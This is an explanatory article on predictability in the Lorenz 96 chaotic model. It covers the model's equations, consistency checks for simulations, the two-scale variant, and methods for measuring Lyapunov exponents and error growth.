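# Predictability horizons in the Lorenz 96 model, and how a forecaster's own uncertainty can show that its forecast is breaking down

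## The Lorenz 96 model and why its forecasts have a limit

The Lorenz 96 model is a ring of simple equations that very crudely imitates the weather around one circle of latitude. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom many people regard as the founder of modern chaos theory (Emanuel, 2011, *Edward Norton Lorenz*), devised it in the 1990s to study how forecast errors grow. The model is small enough that a researcher can run thousands of forecasts on an ordinary computer and compare each one with the truth, which the researcher also computes. Like the atmosphere, it is chaotic, so two almost identical starting points eventually lead to quite different weather.

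### States, attractors and chaos

The state of a model is the full list of values of its variables at one instant. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, gives the pendulum as an easy case, since its state is just two numbers, its angle and its angular velocity. The weather models that forecasting centres ran at the time had more than ten million variables, and the standard Lorenz 96 model has 40. The sequence of states a model passes through over time is its trajectory. All these systems are deterministic, which means that any one state on a trajectory fixes all the later ones.

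In a system with friction, trajectories from very different starting points usually end up in the same restricted set of states, called the attractor. For a pendulum with friction, the attractor is a single state, hanging still. For a chaotic system, it is typically an intricate set through which the trajectory moves without settling into a cycle. The climatology consists of the statistics of the states along a very long run, such as a variable's mean and standard deviation σ. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, similarly distinguished weather, the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, from climate, the statistics of many states. A forecaster who knows nothing about today's state can still use the climatology as a forecast.

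A deterministic system that stays within bounds is chaotic if tiny errors in its starting state grow exponentially on average. The growth rate varies from place to place on the attractor. Smith points out that Lorenz's earlier chaotic model, a set of three equations from 1963, has regions where every small error shrinks for a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives a weather example in *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*. From one starting state, small errors leave a forecast of cold, dry conditions unchanged, while from another, the forecasts agree for a few days and then diverge. A forecaster would therefore like to know which days are easier to forecast.

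### The model and its terms

Lorenz presented the model at a seminar that ECMWF held from 4 to 8 September 1995. ECMWF's *Annual seminar on predictability* page lists the talk as "Predictability: a problem partly solved". The proceedings came out in 1996, hence the model's name, and the paper later reappeared as a chapter in a book. Lorenz then used the model with a colleague at the same institute, Kerry Emanuel, for a study of where extra weather observations would do the most good. Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, gave every site the same equation. With the forcing written first, it reads

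dX_j/dt = F − X_j + X_{j−1}(X_{j+1} − X_{j−2}), for j = 1, …, N.

X_j is the value of an unspecified weather quantity, perhaps temperature or vorticity (the local spin of the air), at site j. The N sites, usually 40, are evenly spaced around a latitude circle, so the last site is next to the first.

The product term represents transport by the wind, which meteorologists call advection. Kerin and Engler (2020), in *On the Lorenz '96 Model and Some Generalizations*, interpret it as an exchange in which, over each short interval, an amount proportional to X_{j+1}X_{j−1} enters site j and an amount proportional to X_{j−2}X_{j−1} leaves it. The term −X_j is damping, which removes a fixed fraction of the amount there. F is the forcing, a constant supply. Kerin and Engler also show that separate coefficients on the three terms would not make the model more general, because a change of units turns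 any such version back into this one with a different F, so F is the only number left to choose once N is fixed.

Transport moves energy around the ring without creating or destroying any. To see this, take the energy as E = ½ΣX_j², multiply each site's equation by X_j and add up all the sites. The transport terms give ΣX_{j−1}X_jX_{j+1} − ΣX_{j−2}X_{j−1}X_j. Each sum runs over every run of three neighbouring sites exactly once, so the two cancel, and what remains is

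dE/dt = −2E + F ΣX_j.

Damping drains the energy, forcing replaces it, and the balance keeps the system within bounds.

Setting every X_j equal to F gives a steady solution, which is stable only for F up to about 8/9. Above that, waves appear. With 40 sites, Lorenz and Emanuel found regular waves moving westward for F below 4 and irregular, chaotic behaviour above it. Vissio and Lucarini (2020), in *Mechanics and Thermodynamics of a New Minimal Model of the Atmosphere*, put the start of chaos at 5 and warn that the model's behaviour depends on F in a complicated way when forcing is moderate. At the usual value, F = 8, the chaos is strong. Highs and lows still drift mostly westward, but a disturbance at one site spreads eastward and reaches around the globe in about 14 days. This eastward spread was an important reason Lorenz and Emanuel chose the model.

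The "days" in that sentence come from a convention. Because the damping term has a coefficient of one, damping alone would shrink a value to about 37% of its size in one model time unit. Lorenz and Emanuel assumed that this takes five days in the atmosphere, which makes 0.05 units equal to six hours. On that assumption, small errors grow about as fast as they do in large weather models. The equations determine a predictability horizon in time units, but converting it to days relies on this assumption.

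Lorenz and Emanuel wrote down the 1996 model as one of the simplest systems with the right kinds of terms. They knew of no way to reach it by simplifying a fuller set of weather equations, whereas Lorenz's 1963 model came from simplifying the equations for a fluid heated from below. *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model* (2009) calls the 1996 equations phenomenological for this reason, meaning that they imitate a behaviour without following from a deeper theory. A horizon measured in the model is therefore not an estimate of how far ahead anyone can forecast real weather.

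### Where forecast errors come from

In *Predictability*, the 2009 reprint of his 1996 paper, Lorenz defines forecast error as the difference between a system's predicted state and the state it actually reaches. This error has two sources. Initial-condition error is present at the start because the forecaster never knows the true state exactly. According to Smith, even a perfect model and an endless record of past observations would not remove it in a chaotic system, since imperfect observations always leave a set of states that the forecaster cannot tell apart. Model error arises because the forecaster's equations differ from those of the true system.

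Lorenz and Emanuel's experiment included both sources of error. They simulated a "true" weather with F = 8 and made the forecasts with F = 7.6, so the forecasting model was slightly wrong. Even if a forecast starts perfectly, each of its variables immediately begins to fall below the truth at a rate of 0.4 per time unit, and chaos then amplifies the gap. Twenty of the sites were land, observed every six hours with small random errors. The other twenty were ocean and had no regular observations, but every six hours the forecaster could choose one of them to measure. Forecasts ran to ten days, and the main tests covered five years of simulated weather.

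Choosing the ocean site at random already helped. The best practical strategy, which Lorenz and Emanuel called multiple replication, used 15 extra estimates of the current state. Each estimate used the same observations with fresh random errors added, so it showed what the forecaster might have believed if the measurement errors had been different. The forecaster then made the extra observation at a place where the estimates disagreed. Over five separate five-year periods, the typical error of a one-day forecast over land was between 0.47 and 0.51, against 0.92 to 1.03 with random choice. By day ten the advantage had shrunk to about a tenth. Another strategy, observing the ocean site that most strongly influences a chosen land site a week later, did no better than random choice. With multiple replication, the forecaster could tell roughly where it was wrong from the disagreement among its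 own estimates, without seeing the true state. Any attempt to use a forecaster's uncertainty as a warning relies on the same effect.

### How an error grows and stops growing

Let x_j be the gap between forecast and truth at site j, and suppose that the forecaster has the right equations. Subtracting the equation for the truth from the equation for the forecast gives

dx_j/dt = X_{j−1}(x_{j+1} − x_{j−2}) + (X_{j+1} − X_{j−2})x_{j−1} − x_j + x_{j−1}(x_{j+1} − x_{j−2}).

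Every term except the last is proportional to the error. The last term is a product of two errors, so it is negligible while the error is tiny. The error then grows in proportion to its size, which makes the growth exponential, though the rate keeps changing with the true state X. When the error becomes comparable in size to the variables themselves, the last term matters and growth slows. Growth stops when forecast and truth are, on average, as far apart as two states picked at random from the attractor, since both stay on it. At this point, called saturation, the forecast still looks like plausible weather but contains no information about the actual weather.

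The limit is hard to extend because errors multiply during the exponential stage. Better observations always help, but each tenfold reduction in the starting error adds only the same fixed amount of lead time.

Knowing that a system is chaotic is not enough to determine how long its forecasts stay useful. Smith stresses that the definition of chaos concerns infinitesimal errors over infinite time, while a forecaster has errors of a definite size and a user with a definite need. A horizon can be defined only once someone sets the largest acceptable error. Lorenz adds that errors can grow at a rate different from the average in the earliest and latest stages, and that slow growth near the end may matter for long-range forecasts.

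### The two-scale version

Real weather also has small, quick processes such as thunderstorms inside large, slow ones such as cyclones. Lorenz added them by attaching J small variables Y_{j,k} to each of K large variables X_k:

dX_k/dt = X_{k−1}(X_{k+1} − X_{k−2}) − X_k + F − (hc/b) Σ_j Y_{j,k}

dY_{j,k}/dt = −cb Y_{j+1,k}(Y_{j+2,k} − Y_{j−1,k}) − c Y_{j,k} + (hc/b) X_k

The first line is the earlier equation with one extra term, the combined effect of the small variables at that site. The small variables form a single ring, with the last one at each site next to the first one at the following site, and their transport term runs in the opposite direction. They have no constant forcing and get their energy from the large variable at their site. The coupling terms cancel in the energy sum, so the small variables gain whatever energy the large ones lose through coupling.

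Carlu, Ginelli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lyapunov analysis of multiscale dynamics* that increasing c makes the small variables faster, increasing b makes them smaller, and h sets the strength of the coupling. Lorenz chose 36 large variables with ten small ones each, 396 in all, and set b = c = 10, h = 1 and F = 10. With these values, the small variables are roughly ten times faster and ten times smaller than the large ones.

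According to *Standing Swells Surveyed Showing Surprisingly Stable Solutions for the Lorenz '96 Model* (2013), Lorenz wanted a more realistic growth rate for large-scale errors. With two scales, the three-stage pattern changes because errors in the fast variables saturate early, while errors in the slow variables are still growing, usually more slowly. The second scale also provides a natural kind of model error. A forecaster who computes only the X variables has to replace the sum over the Y variables with a formula in X, called a parameterization. Weather centres face the same problem with clouds too small for their grids. *A topological perspective on weather regimes* (2021), which uses a smaller version with eight large and 32 small variables, cites several studies that have tested such formulas on the model.

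### A benchmark, and the complaint that it is too easy

Vissio and Lucarini list fields that have adopted the model, including data assimilation (the blending of observations into a forecast model), ensemble forecasting, parameterization and the study of extreme events. The model is practical because researchers know the truth exactly, can control how chaotic the system is with a single number, and can make the ring as long as they like. It is also closer to the forecaster's real problem than the 1963 model, because errors grow in many directions in the long run instead of only one. ECMWF still uses it in its training course, for which Leutbecher (2024) calls it an "ideal toy" in *Predictability and Ensemble Forecasting with Lorenz-96 systems*. Researchers also still use it to test machine-learning methods. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*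 (2026), for example, does so with Lorenz's own two-scale settings.

Lorenz and Emanuel were the first to list what the Lorenz 96 model lacks. It has no height or north–south direction, no explosively deepening cyclones and no sharp fronts. Neighbouring sites are almost uncorrelated, so an observation at one site gives little information about the next. Vissio and Lucarini object that the model has only one form of energy, whereas storms in the atmosphere draw on energy stored in temperature differences. Their own model adds a temperature-like variable at each site to supply this second form.

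Towards Data Science's *Lorenz '96 is too easy!* argues that the model is too easy a test for machine learning. It describes fitting a straight line that predicts the small variables' effect on each large variable from the value of that large variable. With this line in place of the small variables, a run of 100 time units reproduced the model's long-run statistics almost exactly. The run stayed stable and did not drift, whereas learned parameterizations in real climate models tend to become unstable or drift. The article still recommends the model as a first check that an algorithm works at all, and argues for a model of intermediate complexity as the next step.

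The complaint is fair about parameterization, though matching long-run statistics is a weaker test than forecasting a particular trajectory, where chaos amplifies small errors. Lorenz and Emanuel defended small models because they let researchers discard bad ideas before spending months on a large model. Their own results suggest caution there too, since methods that trace a forecast's sensitivity back to its starting state did poorly in their experiment, yet related methods had already improved short-range forecasts in full-size weather models.

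## Setting up a run and checking that it is right

A program for the Lorenz 96 model takes about twenty lines, and one with a mistake often still produces plausible irregular waves. It therefore helps to know some numbers that a correct run must reproduce. Several follow from the equations without a simulation.

### Running the model

The first step is to choose N and F. *Travelling waves and their bifurcations in the Lorenz-96 model* (Van Kekem and Sterk, 2017) lists 14 applications of the model, 11 of which used F = 8 on rings of 36 or 40 sites. A run can start from the steady solution, X_j = F at every site, plus a small disturbance, without which the state would not change. Lorenz and Emanuel multiplied the value at site 20 by 1.001, changing it from 8 to 8.008.

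The computer then moves the state forward in short steps. Most studies use the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the equations four times per step. Write f(X) for the list of all N right-hand sides and Δt for the step. Then

k₁ = f(X), k₂ = f(X + ½Δt k₁), k₃ = f(X + ½Δt k₂), k₄ = f(X + Δt k₃),

X(t + Δt) ≈ X(t) + (Δt/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄).

The program has to finish computing f for every site before it changes any of them. Lorenz and Emanuel found by trial and error that a step of 0.05, or six hours, keeps the calculation stable, and *Revising the stochastic iterative ensemble smoother* (2019) lists this step among the model's standard settings. Some studies use a smaller step, such as 0.005 in *Long short-term memory embedded nudging schemes for nonlinear data assimilation* (2020). Halving the step cuts the method's error over a fixed short period about sixteenfold, so a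 simple test is to run the model from the same state with steps of 0.05 and 0.025 and compare the results after a day or two. Comparing them after two months would not test the step size, because chaos separates the two runs by then whatever the step.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the truth and the forecasts use the same time step. Grudzien, Bocquet and Carrassi (2020), in *On the numerical integration of the Lorenz-96 model*, point out that if both use the same equations, parameters and numerical scheme, the only uncertainty left is in the starting state and the observations. If the truth runs at a step of 0.005 and the forecasts at 0.05, the coarser step adds a small model error. They also add random forcing to the model, and the numerical scheme then needs more careful choice, because the truth has to follow one particular random path accurately, while an ensemble of forecasts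 only has to have the right statistics.

The modeller discards the start of a run, called the transient, because the state has not yet reached the attractor. For their forecasting experiments, Lorenz and Emanuel began from random values with mean F/4 and standard deviation F/2 and dropped the first 90 days, or 18 time units. They allowed three years for the run that started near X = F. Other studies have dropped as little as nine time units, as in *A comparison of nonlinear extensions to the ensemble Kalman filter* (2021), or as much as 1,000. A safe way to choose the cutoff is to compute the mean and standard deviation over successive blocks of the run and keep only the data from the point where these values stop drifting.

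### Two identities that any long run must satisfy

Over a long run the energy E stays within bounds, so the two terms in dE/dt = −2E + F ΣX_j must balance on average. If m is the long-run mean of X, the balance says that the mean of X² equals Fm. The variance is the mean of X² minus m², which gives

σ² = m(F − m).

Lorenz and Emanuel measured a mean of m = 2.3 at F = 8. The identity σ² = m(F − m) then gives a standard deviation of σ = √(2.3 × 5.7), about 3.6, which matches their simulation. Because a variance cannot be negative, m must lie between 0 and F, and σ is at most F/2. Errors saturate at σ√2, about 5.1 here, so a wrong σ would also give the wrong saturation level.

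Averaging the model equation itself, without multiplying by X_j first, gives another relation. Let r₁ be the correlation between neighbouring sites and r₂ the correlation between sites two apart. The transport term averages to σ²(r₂ − r₁), and damping and forcing together average to F − m. These must cancel, and dividing by σ² = m(F − m) leaves

r₁ − r₂ = 1/m.

At F = 8, r₁ − r₂ should be about 0.43. Lorenz and Emanuel found r₁ close to zero, so r₂ must be around −0.4, which means a site tends to be low when the site two places away is high. This relation reveals an error that the variance identity does not. If a program has the sign of the whole transport term reversed, that term still conserves energy and the run still satisfies σ² = m(F − m), but r₁ − r₂ comes out as −1/m instead of 1/m.

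*Analysing spatially extended high-dimensional dynamics by recurrence plots* (Marwan, Kurths and Foerster, 2014) prints the damping term with the neighbour's value, X_{j−1}, in place of X_j. This is probably just a misprint, since the paper's results agree with earlier work, but a program that used the printed equation would produce a variance that does not match m(F − m).

Both identities test whether the equations are coded correctly, but they cannot show whether the run is chaotic. A regular wave also satisfies both, and the steady state satisfies the variance identity with m = F and σ = 0.

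### Where the steady state becomes unstable

Near the steady state, a small disturbance x_j obeys

dx_j/dt = F(x_{j+1} − x_{j−2}) − x_j.

A wave around the ring has x_j proportional to e^{ikj}, where k is the change of phase from one site to the next. Its amplitude grows at the rate F(cos k − cos 2k) − 1. The term in brackets is largest when cos k = 1/4, where it equals 9/8, so no wave can grow until F exceeds 8/9. The fastest-growing wave is 4.77 sites long. A ring of 40 sites must hold a whole number of waves, and the nearest fit is eight waves of five sites each, which start to grow at F = 0.894. In Lorenz and Emanuel's simulations, growth starts at F = 0.895.

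Two runs, at F = 0.85 and F = 0.95, will test a program against this. The disturbance should die away in the first and grow slowly in the second. At 0.95 it takes about 11 time units to double, so the test needs a run of 100 units or more. The crests should move westward, towards lower site numbers, at about 1.09 sites per time unit. If they move the other way, the program has the ring's indices reversed.

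By the same formula, the eight-wave disturbance at F = 8 grows at a rate of about 7.9 per time unit near the steady state. It doubles in about 10.5 hours, whereas small errors on the attractor take about two days to double. If a run starts near X = F, a growth rate measured before the transient has passed will therefore be several times too high.

### What 40 sites do as F rises

The regular waves that form below F = 4 always settle into a pattern of eight, even though every pattern from four to twelve waves can grow from the steady state once F passes 2. Lorenz and Emanuel explain that the growing waves take energy from the mean, which lowers it until only the eight-wave pattern can still grow. Above F = 4, the waves cannot remove energy fast enough to offset the forcing, and the regular pattern breaks down.

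Van Kekem and Sterk's calculations agree with this. A wave five sites long repeats eight times around a 40-site ring, so the ring behaves like eight copies of a five-site ring. In the five-site ring, the regular wave gives way at F ≈ 3.94 to one that takes twice as long to repeat, and the same change appears at the same F in rings of 10, 15 and so on up to 50 sites. The later steps towards chaos depend on the ring's length. The five-site ring becomes chaotic only near F = 6.7. Van Kekem and Sterk found that chaos set in between F = 3 and F = 7 at every ring size they examined except four sites.

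Published thresholds for chaos therefore vary, and some are wrong for the usual ring. *Strategic Monte Carlo Methods for State and Parameter Estimation* (2018) puts the onset at about 8, citing Lorenz and Emanuel, who give 4.

### Why a benchmark claim must state N and F

In *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model*, Karimi and Paul estimated how the dimension of the attractor depends on the number of variables N and the forcing F. The dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to specify a state on the attractor. Distant parts of a long ring hardly affect each other, so each should add its own share, and the dimension should grow in proportion to N. Karimi and Paul ran the model with a step of 1/64, discarded the first 1,000 time units, and continued each run to about 500,000.

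One study ran rings of 4 to 50 sites at F = 5, each from ten random starts, and found that periodic and chaotic motion alternated as the ring grew. An earlier version of the paper reports that, from 27 sites upwards, chaos occurs over ranges of about four ring sizes, separated by periodic gaps of about one. A ring of 47 sites was chaotic, but one of 38 carried a steady travelling wave, so a method that forecasts the 38-site ring far into the future has only had to learn a repeating wave. Among the chaotic rings, the dimension departed from proportional growth by up to 17% from 27 sites upwards, and by 77% at 22 sites. The waves at this forcing are about five sites long and stretch as the ring lengthens, until there is room for one more. When the extra wave fits neatly, the motion becomes regular.

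At F = 10, every ring of 5 to 50 sites was chaotic from each of 50 random starts. Departures from proportional growth reached about 5% in the small rings and were negligible above 40 sites. So with strong forcing and at least 40 sites, the exact value of N matters little. Lorenz and Emanuel found that going from 40 sites to 80 doubles the number of highs and lows without making them narrower, as if the planet's circumference had doubled.

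*Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model* shows that the time scale of error growth shortens steadily as F rises from 5 to 30. *Error Analysis of Triangular Optimal Transport Maps for Filtering* (2025) calls F = 10 the typical value, but most other studies use 8. According to Lorenz and Emanuel, raising F from 8 to 10 cuts the doubling time of small errors from 2.1 days to 1.5. A forecaster tested at 8 will therefore seem to predict further ahead than an equally good one tested at 10.

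Van Kekem and Sterk found that with 36 sites and F between about 0.91 and 3.16, a seven-wave and an eight-wave pattern are both stable, so the starting state determines which one the run settles into. Repeating a run from several random starts would reveal this.

### Faults and how they show

With too few variables, the model may not be chaotic. With three sites, j + 1 and j − 2 are the same site, so the transport term vanishes and every run decays to the steady state. A four-site ring becomes chaotic only when F reaches 11.84, so at F = 8 it is periodic. A quick test for chaos is to rerun the model with 0.0001 added to one site. In Lorenz and Emanuel's 40-site run, the two solutions stayed visually indistinguishable for about a month and then diverged. In a periodic run, they stay close together. Small rings can also be chaotic but easier for state estimation than the standard 40-site ring.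 *Probing robustness of nonlinear filter stability numerically using Sinkhorn divergence* (2022) uses ten sites because both of the state-estimation methods it compares work reasonably well at that size, so success there does not automatically carry over to 40.

A transient left in the data makes the mean drift from block to block. After a start near X = F = 8, the mean falls from about 8 towards 2.3. Short runs are especially likely to be affected. Horenko (2026), in *On a joint simultaneous learning of relevant feature subsets and subspaces*, compared machine-learning methods on 40-site runs at F = 8 and F = 12 that lasted ten time units, or 50 days. The paper describes discarding an opening stretch for its other test system, a model of hot plasma, but not for Lorenz 96. Lorenz and Emanuel discarded a stretch nearly twice as long as Horenko's whole run. Horenko's forecasts also looked at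 most 0.04 time units ahead, which is under five hours. Very small errors at that range show that the method can interpolate a smooth motion over a short time, but not how far ahead it could forecast.

If the time step is too long, the numbers may grow without limit until the program fails. A milder error is harder to spot, because the waves look normal while the scheme adds or removes a little energy at every step. The variance then differs from m(F − m), and the difference shrinks with a shorter step. A difference caused by too short a run shrinks as the run gets longer.

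Confusing model time units with days produces errors of a factor of five, since a doubling time of 0.42 time units is the same as one of 2.1 days. In DART, the data-assimilation package of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the settings for a later family of Lorenz models let the user assign any real duration to a model step, so a figure in days from such a run means little without that setting. It is safest to report results in time units and give days alongside.

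Results from the two-scale model do not transfer to the one-scale model, even when F and the number of variables match. *Standing Swells Surveyed Showing Surprisingly Stable Solutions for the Lorenz '96 Model* notes that a two-scale model with eight large variables and four small ones attached to each is commonly called the "Lorenz 40-variable" model, which a reader could easily mistake for the one-scale ring of 40 equal sites. The same study found regular travelling waves in the two-scale model at forcings where the one-scale model is strongly chaotic. With 21 large variables, 30 small ones attached to each, and F = 12, the motion settled into a repeating pattern. Adding small variables seemed to act much like lowering F, which makes sense because the small variables take their energy from the large ones. The two-scale model also needs a shorter time step, because its small variables move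 much faster. Both this study and *Inference of stochastic parameterizations for model error treatment* (2018), which runs the two-scale model at F = 20, use a step of 0.001, one-fiftieth of the usual one-scale step.

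## Measuring how fast small errors grow

A run that passes these checks can be used to measure λ₁, the average rate at which a tiny error grows. Lorenz defined the leading Lyapunov number as the long-term average factor by which an infinitesimal error grows or shrinks per unit of time, and λ₁ is the logarithm of that factor. The size of an error, written |x| below, is the square root of the sum of the squared errors at all N sites.

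Researchers measure λ₁ with a twin experiment, which needs only the model itself, or with the linearized equations. The second method takes more programming, but it gives all N exponents and allows exact checks.

### The twin experiment

A twin experiment runs the same model from two almost equal states and measures the gap between them. In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (1965), Lorenz estimated error growth in this way three decades before the Lorenz 96 model existed. For Lorenz 96, the steps are:

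1. Run the model past its transient and take the final state as the truth.
2. Copy that state and add a small random number to each site, scaled so that the whole error has size d₀ = 10⁻⁶.
3. Run both copies for one time unit.
4. Measure the size d of the gap and record ln(d/d₀).
5. Multiply the gap by d₀/d, which restores its original size and keeps its direction, and add it to the true state to make a new twin.
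6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, discard the first few dozen records, and average the rest. With an interval of one time unit, this average is λ₁.

Rescaling keeps the error small for as long as the experiment lasts. Without it, at F = 8, the error between two runs that started 10⁻⁶ apart would saturate after about ten time units, which is too short to sample the whole attractor. The early records have to be discarded because the initial error points in an arbitrary direction and takes time to turn towards the directions in which errors grow.

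The gap d₀ can be too small or too large. Double-precision arithmetic rounds values near 10 by about 10⁻¹⁵, so a gap of 10⁻¹⁴ would be largely rounding noise. A gap of 0.1 would no longer grow in proportion to its size. A simple test is to repeat the experiment with d₀ ten times smaller and ten times larger. The estimate of λ₁ should change no more than it does between two runs from different starting states.

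### The linearized equation

The other method follows infinitesimal errors directly. Dropping the product of two errors from the error equation leaves

dx_j/dt = X_{j−1}(x_{j+1} − x_{j−2}) + (X_{j+1} − X_{j−2})x_{j−1} − x_j.

In matrix form this is dx/dt = J(X)x, where J is the Jacobian. Row j of J has only four nonzero entries: −X_{j−1} in column j − 2, X_{j+1} − X_{j−2} in column j − 1, −1 in column j, and X_{j−1} in column j + 1.

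If a program stepped 40 different errors forward with this equation, they would soon all point in nearly the same direction, because the fastest-growing part of each one takes over. The remedy is to make them perpendicular again at regular intervals. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) gives the standard procedure, Benettin's algorithm:

1. Choose N random errors and store them as the columns of a matrix V.
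2. Step the model forward, and step every column of V forward with the linearized equation, using the current values of X.
3. After a fixed interval, factor V into QR with a library routine. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R has zeros below its diagonal.
4. Record the logarithm of the absolute value of each diagonal entry of R, and replace V with Q.
5. Repeat. The i-th exponent is the sum of the records for the i-th entry, divided by the total time.

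The method works because R records volumes. The length of the first column grows at the average rate λ₁, the area spanned by the first two at λ₁ + λ₂, the volume spanned by the first three at λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃, and so on. Each diagonal entry of R is the factor by which the next column multiplies the volume, so its logarithm gives the next exponent. Making the columns perpendicular does not change these volumes.

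*Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model* used an interval of one time unit between these steps. In a Runge–Kutta program, each of the four evaluations of the linearized equation should use the same state X as the matching evaluation of the model. The linear step is then the exact derivative of the model's step, and a tiny twin error should follow it closely.

According to *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems*, if the time step is constant, the small error in each step can persist in the average however long the run continues. The paper proves that, for a class of linear systems, the exponents converge if the steps shrink during the run, slowly enough that the total time still goes to infinity. It also includes a test of the method on Lorenz 96, although the proof does not cover nonlinear models. For most purposes, it is enough to halve the time step and check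 that the exponents stay the same to the required accuracy.

### Three checks on the exponents

The N Lyapunov exponents of the Lorenz 96 model add up to −N. Their sum is the exponential rate at which the volume of a small cloud of states changes, which equals the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. Every diagonal entry is −1, because the transport term at site j does not contain X_j. With 40 sites, the sum is therefore −40 for any forcing and any state, and the cloud's volume shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁷ per time unit, even while the cloud stretches in some directions.

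One Lyapunov exponent must be zero in a chaotic run, because an error that puts the forecast slightly ahead of the truth on the same trajectory neither grows nor shrinks in the long run.

A program can satisfy the sum rule and still give a wrong λ₁, because a mistake in the off-diagonal entries leaves the sum unchanged. Running only the linearized part of the program, with X held at the steady state X_j = F, can reveal such a mistake. The exponents should then equal the growth rates F(cos k − cos 2k) − 1 for the 40 waves that fit on the ring, which run from 7.94 down to −17 at F = 8. If the transport entries have the wrong sign, the largest exponent is 15. This test needs a time step shorter than 0.05, because a step of 0.05 is too long to follow the fastest decay accurately.

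### The values for the standard ring

An error that grows as e^{λ₁t} doubles when λ₁t = ln 2 = 0.693. With Lorenz and Emanuel's doubling time of 0.42 units at F = 8, or 2.1 days, this gives

λ₁ = 0.693/0.42 = 1.65 per time unit.

With one time unit equal to five days, the leading Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, is 0.33 per day. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ₁, is 0.61 units, or 3.0 days. At this rate, an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in ln(10,000)/0.33, or 28 days, which is consistent with the month for which Lorenz and Emanuel's two runs stayed indistinguishable.

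Lorenz and Emanuel also found 13 positive exponents, which means that errors grow in 13 independent directions, and an attractor of dimension about 27.1. The dimension comes from the Kaplan–Yorke formula. Adding the exponents from the largest downwards gives the growth rate of a line, an area, a volume and so on, and the dimension is the number of exponents at which the total reaches zero. If K is the last whole number for which the sum is not negative, then

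D = K + (λ₁ + … + λ_K)/|λ_{K+1}|,

where the fraction interpolates between K and K + 1.

The table compares these values with those for F = 10, also from Lorenz and Emanuel, and with those for a smaller, more weakly forced ring, from *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (Maiocchi, Lucarini and colleagues, 2023). The conversions above give the rates and times missing from the papers.

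| | N = 40, F = 8 | N = 40, F = 10 | N = 20, F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 0.42 units (2.1 days) | 0.30 units (1.5 days) | 1.28 units (6.4 days) |
| λ₁ per time unit | 1.65 | 2.31 | 0.54 |
| λ₁ per day | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Lyapunov time | 0.61 units (3.0 days) | 0.43 units (2.2 days) | 1.85 units (9.3 days) |
| Positive exponents | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| Kaplan–Yorke dimension | 27.1 | 29.4 | 9.25 |

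Other calculations support these dimensions. *Stochastic Parameterization using Compressed Sensing* (2021) obtained a dimension of 29.47 with 40 sites and F = 10, and its running averages settled by about 1,000 time units. It lists 14 positive exponents, but its counts of positive, neutral and negative exponents add up to 41 instead of 40, so one of them must be off by one. *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model* used rings of 15 to 35 sites and fitted the dimension per site as 0.93 − 4.03F^{−1.32}. For 40 sites, this formula gives 26.8 at F = 8 and 29.5 at F = 10.

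The same paper's formula for the Lyapunov time, 0.158 + 123.8F^{−2.6}, is less accurate at these forcings. It gives 0.71 units at F = 8, whereas Lorenz and Emanuel's doubling time implies 0.61. Because the formula has to cover forcings from 5 to 30, it cannot replace a direct measurement at the forcing in use. The length of the ring matters much less than the forcing. At F = 10, the Lyapunov spectra for rings of 40 to 50 sites fall on one curve when each exponent is plotted against its rank divided by N. A longer ring has more growing directions, but its fastest errors grow at about the same rate.

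### Why averages mislead

Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999) showed in *Uncertainty dynamics and predictability in chaotic systems* that average error, plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, follows a straight line with slope λ₁ only under four conditions. The model must be perfect. The errors must be infinitesimal and point in the local direction that belongs to λ₁, which is the direction any error from the distant past would have taken by now. The average must be a geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the logarithms. The starting states must cover the attractor.

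Most forecasters use the root-mean-square error instead, which can grow faster than the typical error. In an example from Smith, an error stays the same on half of all steps and quadruples on the other half. The geometric mean growth is a factor of √(1 × 4) = 2 per step, so this system has the same λ₁ as one in which errors double at every step. The root-mean-square growth over one step is √((1 + 16)/2), or about 2.92. If the steps are independent, after ten steps the typical error has grown about 1,000 times and the root-mean-square error about 44,000 times. A few cases with many quadruplings account for most of the root-mean-square error.

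If the logarithm of the growth factor over a time t is normally distributed with mean λ₁t and variance vt, the root-mean-square error grows at the rate λ₁ + v. This rate exceeds λ₁ by more when growth varies more between cases. Once the fastest-growing errors approach saturation, they stop raising the average and the root-mean-square curve flattens, although many of the other errors are still tiny.

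The average doubling time is not the inverse of the average growth rate. If errors double twice a day from half of all starting states and once every two days from the other half, the average rate is 1.25 doublings a day, whose inverse is 0.8 days. But the average of the two doubling times, half a day and two days, is 1.25 days.

Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995), in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz Modell*, examined the doubling time in Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model. They concluded that the average doubling time need not be typical of the system and that predictability itself varies. Smith and colleagues later found that in this model, λ₁ implies a doubling time of 0.77 time units, while the average over many starting states was 1.00 and the median was 0.63. The average is higher because errors shrink for a while in parts of the attractor, which greatly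 delays some doublings. In the Moore–Spiegel system, another chaotic three-variable system, λ₁ implies 4.17 but the median was only 0.24, about 17 times shorter.

An error's second doubling may take less time than its first. In the 1963 model, the average time to quadruple was 1.32 units, much less than twice the average time to double. Many errors grew in bursts and quadrupled soon after doubling. Extrapolating from one doubling to the next therefore fails in these systems, even while the error is infinitesimal.

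These figures are for three-variable systems, and the growth rate on the 40-site ring need not vary as much. For the ring, Lorenz and Emanuel report only that errors can grow considerably faster or slower than λ₁ over limited intervals. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (Vannitsem, 2017) reviewed a range of atmospheric models and found that the local growth rate associated with λ₁ varies less as a model's resolution increases. Errors of realistic size still grew in a complicated way, far from what the exponents would suggest.

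### Measuring growth from a particular state

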